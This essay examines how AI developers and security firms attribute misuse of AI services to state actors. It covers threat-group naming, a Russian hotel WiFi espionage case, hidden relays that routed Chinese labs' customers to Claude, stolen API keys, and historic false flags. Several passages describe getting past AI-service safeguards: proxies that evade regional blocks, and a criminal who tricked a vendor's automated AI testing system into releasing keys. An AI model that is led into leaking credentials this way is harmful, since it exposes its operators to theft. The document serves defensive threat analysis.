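Microsoft names groups after weather, with Blizzard for Russia, Typhoon for China, Sandstorm for Iran and Sleet for North Korea. CrowdStrike uses animals for the same countries, respectively Bear, Panda, Kitten and Chollima (a mythical winged horse). Mandiant popularized numbered names such as APT28. Companies also rename groups, as when Microsoft changed "Strontium" to Forest Blizzard.

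Branding explains some of this variety, but the companies also see different evidence. Each one groups the intrusions that its own customers suffer, and it may not know about the rest. Suppose two companies have each put ten intrusions under their own label, and six of the intrusions appear under both. Analysts would reasonably say that the two labels describe the same group. But if an AI account matches one of the first company's ten intrusions, chosen at random, there is a 40% chance that the second company hasn't put that intrusion under its label. The second company may have missed the other four intrusions, or the first may have merged two groups by mistake.

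Microsoft wrote in 2024 that each of its groups "overlaps with" those of other researchers, which leaves room for differences between them. Readers still tend to treat the names as synonyms. They may then associate an account that matched only part of Forest Blizzard's activity with everything published about APT28.

OpenAI has used several companies' names for threat groups. In February 2024, all five names it used were Microsoft's. In its June 2025 report, it used CrowdStrike's names Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda. In the same report, it called an Iranian operation STORM-2035, a Microsoft label, but said only that "the industry" tracked the operation under that name. To check the evidence behind these names, a reader had to know which company each came from.

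OpenAI was clearer in its October 2025 report, where it credited the name UNK_DROPPITCH to Proofpoint and UTA0388 to Volexity. It said that the Chinese-speaking accounts overlapped with both. This does not prove that the two labels cover the same people, because the accounts could have matched a part of each label's activity that the other company had not seen.

In June 2025, Microsoft and CrowdStrike published a joint mapping of their names for threat groups, after their analysts had compared information on more than 80 groups. They agreed, for example, that Microsoft's Volt Typhoon is CrowdStrike's Vanguard Panda. Both companies keep their own names and evidence, but a hospital or ministry can use the mapping to see that two warnings probably concern the same attackers. The mapping does not show that either company was right about which government the attackers work for. Someone also has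 to match an AI developer's labels, such as GTG-20006, to these names separately.

### GTG-20006

The clearest example of such a match is the Russian espionage case in Anthropic's September report. Anthropic identified one operator as a Russian speaker who used the handle "JackPoterz". It said the operators' methods and targets were consistent with espionage linked to the Russian state.

The targets are the better evidence. The operators scanned the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, and spent several days taking it apart to learn who supplied the parts. They also took over WhatsApp accounts and exported conversations in Russian and Ukrainian. The people they targeted this way included at least two former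 high-level Ukrainian officials.

The operators also had a platform, including a tool they called "Embassy Kit", for stealing email from Microsoft's cloud service. They used it to take messages from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It is hard to think of a customer other than Russia who would want all of this material, though a criminal could sell some of it. A few targets, such as a Southeast Asian government body that tracks shipping, fit this explanation less well.

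Deciding which Russian agency was responsible is harder. The US and British governments say Midnight Blizzard is part of the SVR, the foreign intelligence service. The SVR would want diplomats' email, but so would military intelligence, which would also have an obvious use for drone designs. The toolkit gives little evidence of which agency it was, because other groups had access to some of the same tools. It included DarkSword, a set of tools for breaking into iPhones that leaked online in March 2026. At least eight groups were using DarkSword by August, according to Cimpanu (2026) in *Russia is behind the recent hotel WiFi hacks*.

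Anthropic wrote that its attribution "is consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard". This means someone else had made the link and Anthropic's findings did not contradict it. Anthropic did not say that it had matched the account to Midnight Blizzard's servers or malware, and it gave no confidence level. CyberScoop wrote that the operator's actions matched "behaviors linked to Midnight Blizzard", which sounds more like a comparison Anthropic had made itself.

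### The hotel WiFi campaign

In part of the operation, the operators changed the DNS settings of hotel guest networks, which determine where a device goes when it looks up a website. This diverted guests to the operators' servers. Public reporting on these attacks changed substantially within about a week.

On 23 July 2026, the security company ReliaQuest described the hotel Wi-Fi campaign in *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality*. It compared the technique with earlier attacks on home and office routers that others had attributed to APT28 but, as SecurityWeek later noted, did not clearly attribute the hotel attacks to anyone. Four days after ReliaQuest's report, *APT28-linked campaign hijacks hotel Wi-Fi for logins* (Lagonsin, 2026) presented the comparison as a link to APT28.

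APT28 was a reasonable suspect. Microsoft's *SOHO router compromise leads to DNS hijacking and adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (2026), published in April, had attributed the router attacks to Forest Blizzard, its name for APT28. Fortune (2017) had also reported that FireEye was "moderately confident" that APT28 had attacked hotel networks in July 2017, and that similar methods had compromised a US government employee's computer the previous autumn.

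On 31 July, Microsoft (2026) attributed the hotel campaign, which it called CaptiveCrunch, to a different group, Storm-2945, which it considers a sub-cluster of Midnight Blizzard. It acknowledged the similarities to Forest Blizzard's operation. APT28 belongs to Russian military intelligence, which, as Cimpanu points out, is a completely different agency from the SVR. If Microsoft is right, two agencies of one government used similar techniques within months of each other, and relying on APT28's history would have led analysts to identify the wrong agency.

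Whether an attribution is "consistent with public reporting", in Anthropic's phrase, depends on when it is made. On 27 July, the phrase would have fit an attribution to APT28, and by September it fit one to Midnight Blizzard.

### Whether the two reports confirm each other

There is good evidence that Anthropic and Microsoft saw the same operation. Both describe altered DNS settings on guest networks, fake error pages that persuaded people to install malware, and malware for Windows and Android. Both also describe device code phishing, in which a victim enters the attacker's code on a genuine Microsoft sign-in page and so gives the attacker access to the victim's account.

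The small details are more distinctive. Anthropic lists a piece of Windows malware called CloudSyncSvc. Microsoft found that the main malware, CornFlake, installed itself under the name "Cloud Sync Service", and that the operators' control panel was titled "CloudSync Console". Both companies also saw malware that stopped the victim's computer from receiving new security signatures. Together these details are almost certainly not a coincidence, though any one of them could be.

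The two reports also complement each other. Microsoft had noticed that the affected networks used similar equipment and management systems, and suspected that the attackers had access to a shared service, but it was still investigating how they got in. Anthropic reported that the attackers had used stolen administrator credentials from the companies that run the hotels' guest WiFi. ReliaQuest thought the attackers wanted corporate travellers' accounts, while Anthropic could see that they were particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine.

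Agreement about the operation is different from agreement about the sponsor. The table below shows where the evidence for each claim comes from.

| Claim | Evidence from Anthropic | Evidence from Microsoft | Do the sources confirm each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies saw one operation | Operators' instructions, tools and plans | Malware and traffic on affected networks | Largely |
| The operators serve Russia | A Russian speaker; Ukrainian and drone-industry targets | Victims similar to those of earlier Russian operations | Partly |
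| They belong to Midnight Blizzard | Consistency with public reporting | Similarities in technique, email theft and victims | Hardly |
| Midnight Blizzard is part of the SVR | None of its own | The US and British governments' attribution | No |

Microsoft's case for the third claim rests mainly on Storm-2945's resemblance to Storm-2372, another sub-cluster that it places under Midnight Blizzard and that used device code phishing throughout 2025. Microsoft also cites how the attackers extracted email and approached victims through messaging apps, and "significant similarities" in whom they targeted. It calls these overlaps distinctive, but says the phishing technique is not fundamentally new and refers readers to a report on other groups that use it. If Microsoft was wrong to place Storm-2372 under Midnight Blizzard, it might have repeated the error with Storm-2945.

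Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their "collaboration and support" during the investigation, without saying what they had contributed. Anthropic may have told Microsoft about the Russian-speaking operator or the Ukrainian targets. If Microsoft used this information in its attribution, the public reporting that Anthropic later cited rested partly on Anthropic's own evidence. This would be circular corroboration, where a claim seems to gain independent support that actually comes from its original source. Nothing published shows that this happened, but readers cannot rule it out.

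Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the operators belong to Midnight Blizzard, and Microsoft's evidence raises the odds to 10 to 1, or 91%. If the reader treats Anthropic's sentence as a second, equally strong confirmation, the odds rise to 100 to 1, or 99%. If Anthropic was only reporting that it agreed with Microsoft, the probability should stay at about 91%, perhaps slightly higher because Anthropic found nothing to contradict Microsoft.

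### Tips, leaks and a rival's report

Outside help sometimes comes as a tip rather than a group name. In GTG-04001, the Russian operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic, a tip from INPACT's All Eyes on Wagner project helped Anthropic start its review. The project's reporting showed that the Wagner Group had created and funded the station in 2017. Anthropic says the reporting also "independently confirmed" the identities of the people involved.

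If Anthropic worked out the names from the account and then found them in the project's reporting, the two sources support each other. But if the tip supplied the names and Anthropic then looked for a matching account, the reporting cannot also confirm them. Anthropic's description is consistent with either sequence.

In GTG-54004, the tip came from OpenAI, which had seen banned users return to its own service. Anthropic searched its own records and found the Kenyan marketer who ordered tweets in batches of 50. It reached its own conclusion that the work was probably domestic and plausibly aligned with Kenya's ruling coalition, but did not identify the marketer or the organisation behind the work. A developer that follows a lead like this has little risk of inheriting the source's errors, because it can check the lead against its own records and discard it if it finds nothing.

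Anthropic drew on journalists' reporting of leaked documents to interpret GTG-54009, the platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf. In 2023, Forbidden Stories had described a surveillance product sold by S2T, using a company brochure found in files leaked from the Colombian military. According to the brochure, the product could create fake accounts, infiltrate private WhatsApp and Telegram groups, collect members' details, and then compromise members' devices through phishing. Anthropic saw the user classify people's political loyalties and build more than 255 synthetic accounts, and said that its findings "independently corroborate" the journalists' investigation.

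The match between the account's activity and the brochure is evidence for the attribution to S2T, but other surveillance companies sell similar products. This evidence is much stronger if Anthropic identified S2T from the account itself. If Anthropic named S2T because the activity resembled the brochure, the resemblance cannot also corroborate the attribution. Anthropic did not explain how it identified S2T. It said that it could not confirm the later stages in the brochure and found no evidence that anyone had used them against real targets before the ban.

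A rival AI company's published report can also show that the same actor was behind two cases. OpenAI said in October 2025 that an influence operation exposed by Anthropic earlier that year was the work of the same actor as "A2Z", which OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. It credited the detail in Anthropic's report for the discovery. Neither company could have known from its own records that the actor used both services. OpenAI did not say which details matched, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the connection is.

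### What the firms have to gain

Threat-intelligence firms sell protection against the groups they describe. Microsoft's report on CaptiveCrunch includes a long guide to detecting the attacks with Microsoft security products. The guide is useful to customers, and it also advertises those products. A famous state group attracts more attention than an unnamed cluster, so a firm has a reason to favor attributing an attack to the famous group when the evidence is nearly balanced.

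People can also pass on a label without the caveats that came with it. Microsoft's software can alert customers that it has detected activity "linked to a Russian state-sponsored threat actor", but Microsoft warns in its guide to the alert that unrelated attackers might trigger it. If a customer reads only the alert and passes it to an AI developer as a tip about Russian spies, a possible false alarm would look like outside evidence.

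The firms and the developers may also have financial ties. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI when they made their joint disclosure, and in November 2025 it announced an investment in Anthropic. These ties give Microsoft less reason to publicly dispute either company's attributions, though they do not make the attributions wrong. But a security company that regularly accused the wrong government would lose credibility with customers, and competitors with their own data would have a commercial reason to expose its mistakes.

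The firms' coverage is also uneven. The five groups in the February 2024 disclosure came from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The largest Western firms sell to Western governments and companies, mostly see attacks on those customers, and rarely publish on Western intelligence agencies. In 2015, however, the Russian company Kaspersky described the Equation Group, which outside researchers widely associate with the US National Security Agency. An AI developer that checks accounts against mainly Western catalogues will find far more Russian and Chinese groups than American ones, even if all of them use its models.

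Developers can partly correct for this by starting with behaviour on their own service. Through its own investigation, Anthropic found the campaign it linked to officials of the UAE, a US partner. It also traced another operation to a French advertising agency. Still, an American agency might use a model under a contract that permits its work, and the developer would then have no misuse to report.

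### How borrowed attributions improve

An AI company that relies on an outside firm's attribution can best avoid repeating the firm's mistakes by checking it against evidence the firm never had. For example, OpenAI held the sign-up record for a ChatGPT account, outsiders had seen phishing messages, and an email address connected the two. Shared indicators let other companies make similar comparisons. But a match shows only that the activities are connected, so a company that has misidentified the government behind the phishing would not discover its error from a match.

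Outsiders can also correct a developer's assessment. After VIGINUM's findings on "Stop News", OpenAI moved the operation from the third to the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an influence operation spreads. Corrections to a group's identity are harder to pass on, because developers, journalists and customers may all have copied the old name into their records.

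A developer can also report an overlap with a known campaign without adopting an outside firm's attribution. In the same October report, OpenAI described a cluster of Korean-speaking accounts whose indicators overlapped with a campaign that the security company Trellix had documented against diplomatic missions in South Korea. OpenAI named Trellix as the source and said that the accounts' language, hours of activity and topics fitted what the industry believes about North Korean hackers, but added that it was "not able to independently make an attribution".

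## How attributions go wrong

OpenAI did not say who was behind the Korean-speaking accounts, but a report that names nobody can still be wrong about which accounts belong together. A developer that also names an operator and a government can be wrong about either one. Attribution is also difficult on AI services because the person who holds an account may not be the person who writes the prompts.

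### Errors at each step

| What goes wrong | How it happens | Who gets the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators merge unrelated accounts | The users share a reseller, a VPN exit or a copied template | One imaginary actor with everybody's targets and employers |
| Investigators take the wrong person for the operator | Someone else is using the account, or passing requests through it | A victim or a middleman |
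| Investigators infer the wrong sponsor | They rely on the operator's country, targets or resemblance to a known group | The wrong agency, or a government that had no part in the work |
| Investigators believe planted evidence | The operator has imitated another group | Whomever the operator chose to frame |

An early mistake can make every later conclusion wrong. Suppose investigators wrongly decide that a hacker, whose account contains no personal details, is the same person as a student who mentions a military university. They will probably link the hacking to the university. Reading more of the student's conversations won't correct the error, because the student really does attend the university and the mistake was in linking the two accounts.

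Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and attribute one operator's accounts to two groups. This is less likely to harm an innocent person, but it can leave some of the operator's accounts open. It can also make the operator's habits look like a method that several groups share.

An attribution can name the wrong sponsor even when every earlier step is correct. Early coverage of the hotel WiFi attacks suggested a Russian military intelligence group, but Microsoft later attributed them to a group from a different Russian agency. Mistaking a contractor for a government employee is the same kind of error.

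### Stolen keys

Someone who steals an API key can sell it or use the model for free. The key also provides what Anthropic calls "cover", because the thief's activity appears under the legitimate owner's name.

Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and probed an online identity service. An investigator who looked only at the account would have found a real company with a real payment card, apparently hacking a retailer. If the company had been in a country hostile to France, the investigator might have suspected state involvement.

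GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over the vendor's keys, then used them to continue attacking the same vendor. The records therefore made it look as if the vendor was attacking itself. Companies often attack their own systems to test their security, so a naive investigator might have concluded that nothing was wrong.

A sudden change in how a customer uses a model is one sign that the account has been stolen. A company that has spent a year summarising invoices is unlikely to start scanning other companies' networks overnight. The change is harder to see if the thief's requests are mixed in with the owner's, as they were in the French-speaking hacktivist's campaign. Investigators then have to sort the traffic request by request instead of judging the account as a whole.

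Investigators can also ask the owner of an API key whether it was stolen, but a guilty owner would say it was. The owner's server logs are better evidence. If the owner's systems did not send the suspicious requests, someone else probably did.

### One account, many customers

A reseller's accounts belong together because one business controls them, but its customers write the prompts. Fortune (2026) described a proxy network, which Anthropic called a "hydra cluster", that ran tens of thousands of accounts at once and spread requests across different keys and cloud providers. Such a network may split one customer's work among many accounts and mix many customers' work in a single account.

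Anthropic faced this risk of misattribution in a biology case. Someone had used an account to produce a grant application for research at a state-associated infectious disease laboratory on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account had a randomly generated email address and connected through anonymising servers in the United States. An analyst could easily have concluded that the laboratory had set up a covert account.

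The account was a reseller's relay. More than a dozen unrelated customers used it to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, and one of them wrote the whole application in about an hour. Anyone who attributed the account to the laboratory would have credited the laboratory with several days of other people's work and mistaken the reseller's precautions for the scientist's. Anthropic traced the account operator's logins to proxies also used by an account farm it had already banned.

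Even the reseller's identity can mislead investigators. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company MiniMax ran a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax. An investigator who identified only the shell company would have missed the AI developer behind it.

Customers may also be wrong about which model they are using. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, claimed to sell cheap access to Claude but sent customers' requests to a different model. So a leaked memo in which an official boasts of using Claude would not prove that Claude did the work.

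### People who did not know they were using Claude

DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the Chinese AI companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude's abilities, made the opposite substitution. Their customers thought they were using a Chinese model, but some of their requests went to Claude. Anthropic describes DeepSeek's relay roughly as follows:

1. A customer sent a request to a DeepSeek model through a programming tool such as Claude Code or OpenCode. (These tools can work with models from several companies.)
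2. DeepSeek checked the request for text that identified the tool, and tagged some of the customers who were using one.
3. It passed selected customers' requests to Claude without telling them.
4. It collected the exchanges to train its own models.

One of these customers was an IT operator working with data from a Russian government agency associated with the Ministry of Defence. The requests contained live credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic did not publish the records of the accounts involved, but Chinese AI companies generally reached Claude through proxy services that opened accounts under false identities. An investigator who didn't know about the relay might have reasoned like this:

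| What the investigator would see | Tempting conclusion | What Anthropic found, or what remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| An account with false details, connecting through a proxy | The user is hiding from Anthropic | The relay was hiding, and the user had no reason to |
| Data from a Russian defence-related agency | The user works for the Ministry of Defence | The user may work for the agency, a contractor or another body |
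| Live credentials for a government database | The user is an administrator, or a hacker who stole them | The user was an IT operator |
| Requests to Claude | A Russian defence body chose an American model | The user chose DeepSeek, and DeepSeek chose Claude |

The investigator could then have announced that the Russian defence ministry was secretly using Claude. If the investigator had traced the account to a Chinese company but not recognised the relay, Chinese espionage against Russia would have seemed just as convincing, because someone in China would have appeared to have working passwords for a Russian government database.

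Attributing all the requests to a single user would have made the error worse. DeepSeek also relayed requests from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police, and from an employee of a Chinese technology company who was analysing internal documents about its flagship AI programme. Anthropic did not say whether these requests came through the same accounts as the Russian ones. If they did, an investigator who assumed a single user would have seen someone collecting Russian defence data, Chinese police records and Chinese corporate secrets. The investigator could have mistaken three groups of people doing their jobs for a foreign intelligence service.

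Anthropic's evidence supports the narrower claims that DeepSeek passed the requests on and that someone who handled a Russian agency's data wrote them. Neither claim implies that the agency approved the use of Claude or even knew about it.

Moonshot's relay raises the same problem. A user whom Anthropic considered likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military loaded surveillance footage of one person into what they thought was Moonshot's Kimi model, to find out whether the person was behaving abnormally. The footage came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites and defence research institutes. An investigator might have taken this for a Chinese military unit evading Anthropic's regional block, or for a foreign spy watching the Chinese military. Moonshot, not the user, had evaded the block.

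A relay is hard to recognise from a single account. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, an average of fewer than six a day per account, which is normal for a human customer. The total traffic reveals the relay. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days average ten per second. Investigators therefore have to look for coordination among accounts before they try to work out who is behind any one of them.

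Relays can also distort the evidence of working hours. Xiaomi, another of the accused companies, saved its customers' sessions and later replayed them through Claude. The times in Anthropic's records would show when Xiaomi ran the replay, which might have been weeks after a customer typed the original prompts in another time zone.

### Olympic Destroyer

In these AI cases, people were mostly trying to save money, get around a block or copy a model, and any false trail was a side effect. Hackers sometimes lay false trails on purpose. The best-known example is the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. During the opening ceremony on 9 February, malware called Olympic Destroyer deleted data from thousands of computers.

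Analysts soon found similarities to the work of hackers from several countries. SecurityWeek reported apparent links to North Korea's Lazarus Group, to Russia's APT28 and, according to the code-comparison company Intezer, to China. Five days after the attack, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) named no culprit. It suggested that this odd mixture might indicate a false flag, meaning evidence planted to make an operation look like someone else's.

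The decisive evidence was the Rich header, a record that Microsoft's programming tools add to most of the files they build. It lists the tools that made the file and how many pieces each contributed. Kaspersky researchers reported on the company's site Securelist that the header in the malware's file-wiping component was identical to one in a Lazarus sample. The two programs also deleted files in a similar way, but the researchers considered that weak evidence of a connection.

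Matching headers would normally mean that the same set-up had built both files. The researchers then compared the header with the rest of the file, and the two did not fit:

- According to the header, the programmers had used Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft toolkit from the 1990s. But the file referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that toolkit came out.
- The file began with startup code that only a much later version, Visual Studio 2010, produces.
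- When someone builds nearly the same program with Visual Studio 2010, it gets a completely different header.

The attackers had copied the header from the Lazarus file. Kaspersky also found a second version of the wiper with an apparently genuine header. This version was timestamped more than an hour and a half after the attack on the Pyeongchang hotels began, and the attackers had removed a 60-minute delay before the computer shut down. Kaspersky thought they had been in a hurry and had forgotten to forge its header.

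This discredited the most incriminating clue against Lazarus but did not identify the real attackers. In October 2020, the US government charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) accuses two of them of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer. Prosecutors called the attempt to blame North Korea a failed "false flag", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian intelligence officers charged by US for cyberattacks*. If these allegations are correct, the early clues linking the malware to APT28 pointed to the right agency but probably the wrong unit, since APT28 is Unit 26165.

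### Turla's Iranian tools

In the second case, other hackers used real Iranian tools. In October 2019, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2019) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an advisory about Turla, a group that Computer Weekly described as having suspected links to Russia's Federal Security Service. Computer Weekly also reported that Turla's attacks had appeared to be Iranian. The group had obtained two Iranian programs, Neuron and Nautilus, along with the cryptographic keys needed to control them. It had also taken over Iranian hackers' servers and used them to send its own malware to victims.

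An investigator with access to only one hacked network might have found an Iranian program taking orders from an Iranian server, and blamed Iran. The two agencies could compare many victims, and several findings exposed Turla:

- **The order of access.** On some victims' systems, a network address associated with Iranian hackers had installed the program, and Turla's servers had connected to it later.
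- **A search for backdoors.** Turla scanned addresses in at least 35 countries for an Iranian backdoor. A log from one victim's system covered more than 3,500 addresses and marked possible finds "!!!MAY BE SHELL!!!". The people who had installed the backdoors would have had less need to search for them.
- **Stolen files.** Data had gone from the Iranian group's own systems to Turla's. It included records of the Iranian hackers' keystrokes, lists of their current victims and the code needed to build their tools.

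The agencies concluded that the Iranians almost certainly did not know Turla was using their tools and access. Turla used them to collect intelligence, and the misleading trail may have been only a convenience. The agencies did not say that Turla mainly wanted to frame Iran.

Investigators could also have made the reverse mistake. The NCSC published two advisories in 2017 and 2018 about Turla's use of Neuron and Nautilus, before analysts established that the programs were very likely Iranian. Anyone who treated the programs as unique to Turla would have blamed Russia for break-ins that Iranians had carried out alone.

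A stolen API key creates much the same problem as a captured server. Each is genuinely linked to its owner, but someone else is using it. Investigators need to establish who controlled it at the time of each action, not just who controlled it at the start.

Planting evidence on an AI service may be easier than forging a file header, because an operator can just name a false employer or write in another language. Investigators can guard against this as Kaspersky did, by comparing the obvious clue with something the operator would have found harder to change. If a user claims to work for a ministry, for example, they can check whether the ministry later published the user's drafts. However, many users lie only to avoid a refusal, so a lie is not always a false flag.

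### What an error can cost

A mistaken ban can affect more people than the one under suspicion. Anthropic tells users that their organisation may be on hold because of unusual activity even when their own account is in good standing. If someone steals a company's API key and the developer blames the company for what the thief does with it, employees may lose access to a tool they need for their work.

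Being named publicly can have more serious consequences. After Anthropic's September report accused seven AI companies of copying Claude, China's internet regulator summoned all seven, then focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot and questioned staff at both (Stan, 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*). The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which broke the story, reported that the regulator was acting on Anthropic's allegation that the two companies had routed sensitive user data to Claude. The regulator can order a company to withdraw a product without going to court. By 22 September it had not decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly.

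Anthropic had attributed far more traffic to Alibaba than to either DeepSeek or Moonshot, but Alibaba was not the regulator's focus. According to a journalist who reported the story, the regulator turned to the other two companies because of the examples in Anthropic's report, which included the Russian defence data and the military surveillance footage. If Anthropic had assigned one of these examples to the wrong company, that company's staff might have had to answer questions without access to the records that could clear them.

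A wrong attribution can also misdirect a victim's defences. An organisation that blames the company whose key was stolen may block that company's network and leave the thief's other routes open. If it mistakes a criminal for a spy, it may be unprepared for a ransom demand.

When one government wrongly accuses another, the accusation can do harm before anyone has time to correct it. Athletes from North and South Korea marched together at the ceremony that Olympic Destroyer disrupted. If South Korea had accepted the forged header and accused the North that week, the accusation could have damaged a rare period of diplomacy. Accusations about AI misuse are already part of the dispute between the United States and China. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) noted that Beijing had rejected related claims in a US intelligence advisory that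 named six Chinese companies.

### Ways to limit the damage

Developers can reply that they can ban an account for conduct alone. Anthropic's stated reasons for banning an account include repeatedly violating its usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location and breaking its terms of service, and none of these requires knowing who employs the user.

This reply works less well when investigators extend a ban from one account to others. Anthropic says it tries to attribute proxy accounts' activity to a specific organisation, so that it can act against the whole network instead of banning accounts one at a time. Some of those accounts may have done nothing suspicious by themselves, so banning them is justified only if the link is correct. When someone misuses a customer's stolen key, it makes more sense to cancel the key than to ban the customer, who didn't carry out the activity.

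Identity checks can help separate users whose network records look alike. A student and a reseller may both connect through a rented server, but the student can show a passport, while the reseller would need thousands. But the check identifies only the account holder. A reseller who passed it would still be sending other people's prompts, and the DeepSeek customers would never have seen the request for ID.

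Criminals can also get past identity checks. GTG-50020 automated identity verification on marketplaces and financial exchanges, and used fake verification pages to take over sessions that real people had verified. If someone took over a verified session on an AI service, the developer would link their activity to another person's genuine passport. Investigators might then be more confident in a false attribution than if they had no identification.

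A third reply is to claim no more than the evidence supports. Anthropic did not allege that the scientists in its five biology cases intended harm. It also withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so no named institution would suffer if it had misjudged a case. One case concerned a grant application for research at a military institute that would alter the chikungunya virus. According to The Next Web, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the *New York Times* that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon.

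Restraint in attribution has drawbacks, because a health ministry can't question an institute that nobody has named, and outsiders can't point out a mistake in a claim too vague to check. As a compromise, a developer can give a separate judgement for each level of attribution. In the DeepSeek case, a developer could say that it was highly confident about which company ran the relay, moderately confident about the kind of data the user handled, and unable to identify the user's employer.

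### The missing error rate

None of the developers' reports on these cases gives an error rate for attributions or withdraws an earlier attribution, though corrections may have appeared elsewhere or been made privately. OpenAI did revise its rating of the "Stop News" operation, but that rating concerned the operation's impact, not who was behind it. The lack of retractions is weak evidence of accuracy, because few people outside a developer have the records needed to find a mistake.

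The closest published figures are for appeals against bans. For July to December 2024, Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) lists 1.1 million banned accounts, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 successful appeals. For January to June 2026, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, about 398,000 appeals and about 42,000 successful ones. The share of appeals that succeeded therefore rose from about 4% to 11%. The company may have banned more people by mistake, reviewed appeals more generously or received a different mix of cases. Most of the increase in bans came in 2026, since the January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists only 1.45 million for the second half of 2025.

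These figures leave a very wide range for the share of bans that were wrong. If every mistaken ban led to a successful appeal, about 0.4% of the bans in early 2026 were mistakes. If the people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the share was about 11%, or 1.2 million accounts. The true share is probably in between, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal, but many won't bother.

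Comparisons with other companies don't narrow the range much. The European Commission reports that online platforms in the EU reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own systems. But those decisions include deleting posts and reducing the visibility of content, as well as closing accounts. A platform with careless reviewers might also reverse very few of its mistakes.

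Appeals review whether the ban was justified, not whether the attribution was correct. If a developer links a spy's account to the wrong agency, the spy still has no grounds for getting the account back. A wrongly accused ministry can't use the appeal form, because the form requires logging in with the banned account.

A developer could measure its attribution errors directly in at least three ways:

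- **Staged cases.** Trusted outsiders could use the service while playing known roles, such as a reseller, a contractor or a thief with a borrowed key. Investigators who didn't know which accounts were staged would try to identify them. Meng and colleagues tested AI models on cases with known answers in a similar way. At detecting false flags, the models scored between 0.29 and 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect.
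- **Blind repeats.** A second team could analyse the original records without seeing the first team's conclusion. If the teams name different operators, at least one is wrong. If they agree, they may still share a mistake.
- **Later evidence.** The developer could record each judgement and its probability when it makes it, then compare them with any confessions, leaked documents or court findings that appear later. About 80% of the judgements it rated at 80% should turn out to be right. The cases that later evidence settles may be easier than the rest, however.

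Small tests can't establish that errors are rare. If investigators made no mistakes in 40 staged cases, their true error rate could still be as high as 7%, with 95% confidence. They would need about 300 cases without a mistake to show that it was below 1%. No developer publishes nearly that many state-linked cases in a year, so most of the evidence would have to come from staged cases.

The results would also need to be separate for each step. Suppose a team groups accounts correctly in 95% of cases, identifies the right operator in 90% of those, and names the right sponsor in 80% of those. It would get all three right in only 68% of cases, which its 95% record on grouping accounts would not show. The team should also report how often it declined to answer, because it could avoid naming the wrong sponsor by never naming one.

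## What outsiders can check: the dispute over GTG-1002

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a handful of them. Within days, security researchers complained that they could not check the claim, and the Chinese government dismissed it as groundless.

### What Anthropic published

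Anthropic's full 13-page report contains the word "Chinese" once, in the sentence that introduces the group, and does not explain how the company identified the hackers. A few details could bear on who they were. Anthropic called the operation "well-resourced" and "professionally coordinated". The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers had Claude sort stolen data by its intelligence value, and they seem to have passed their access on to other teams.

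Anthropic did not present these details as evidence of a link to China, and they would be weak evidence of one. Criminals also sort what they steal and sell access to other criminals. Anthropic warned in its report that less experienced groups could now carry out attacks on this scale.

Anthropic left out the evidence that normally supports an attribution. It published no network addresses, domains or file fingerprints, and did not mention the language of the prompts, the hackers' working hours or any known group they resembled. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, pointed out that Anthropic had disclosed neither how it identified the hackers nor whom they had targeted.

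### The reasons Anthropic gave in an interview

In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Anthropic's Jacob Klein gave some reasons for the attribution. He said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored actors, and that its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence agency, would have wanted. The hackers also mostly worked from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein added that he could not reveal everything.

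The overlap in infrastructure could be the strongest of this evidence, depending on what was shared. If GTG-1002 used a server that only a Chinese agency had ever controlled, the other clues would hardly matter. Renting from the same hosting company as earlier groups would be weak evidence, because many innocent customers do the same. Klein did not say what the overlap was, and he compared the group with earlier Chinese actors in general rather than with a particular one.

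Outsiders cannot test the claim about targets either, because Anthropic named only their industries. Banks and chemical companies would interest many governments and criminals. By contrast, FireEye named the countries and ministries that APT28 had targeted, so it could argue in 2014 that those targets matched Russia's interests.

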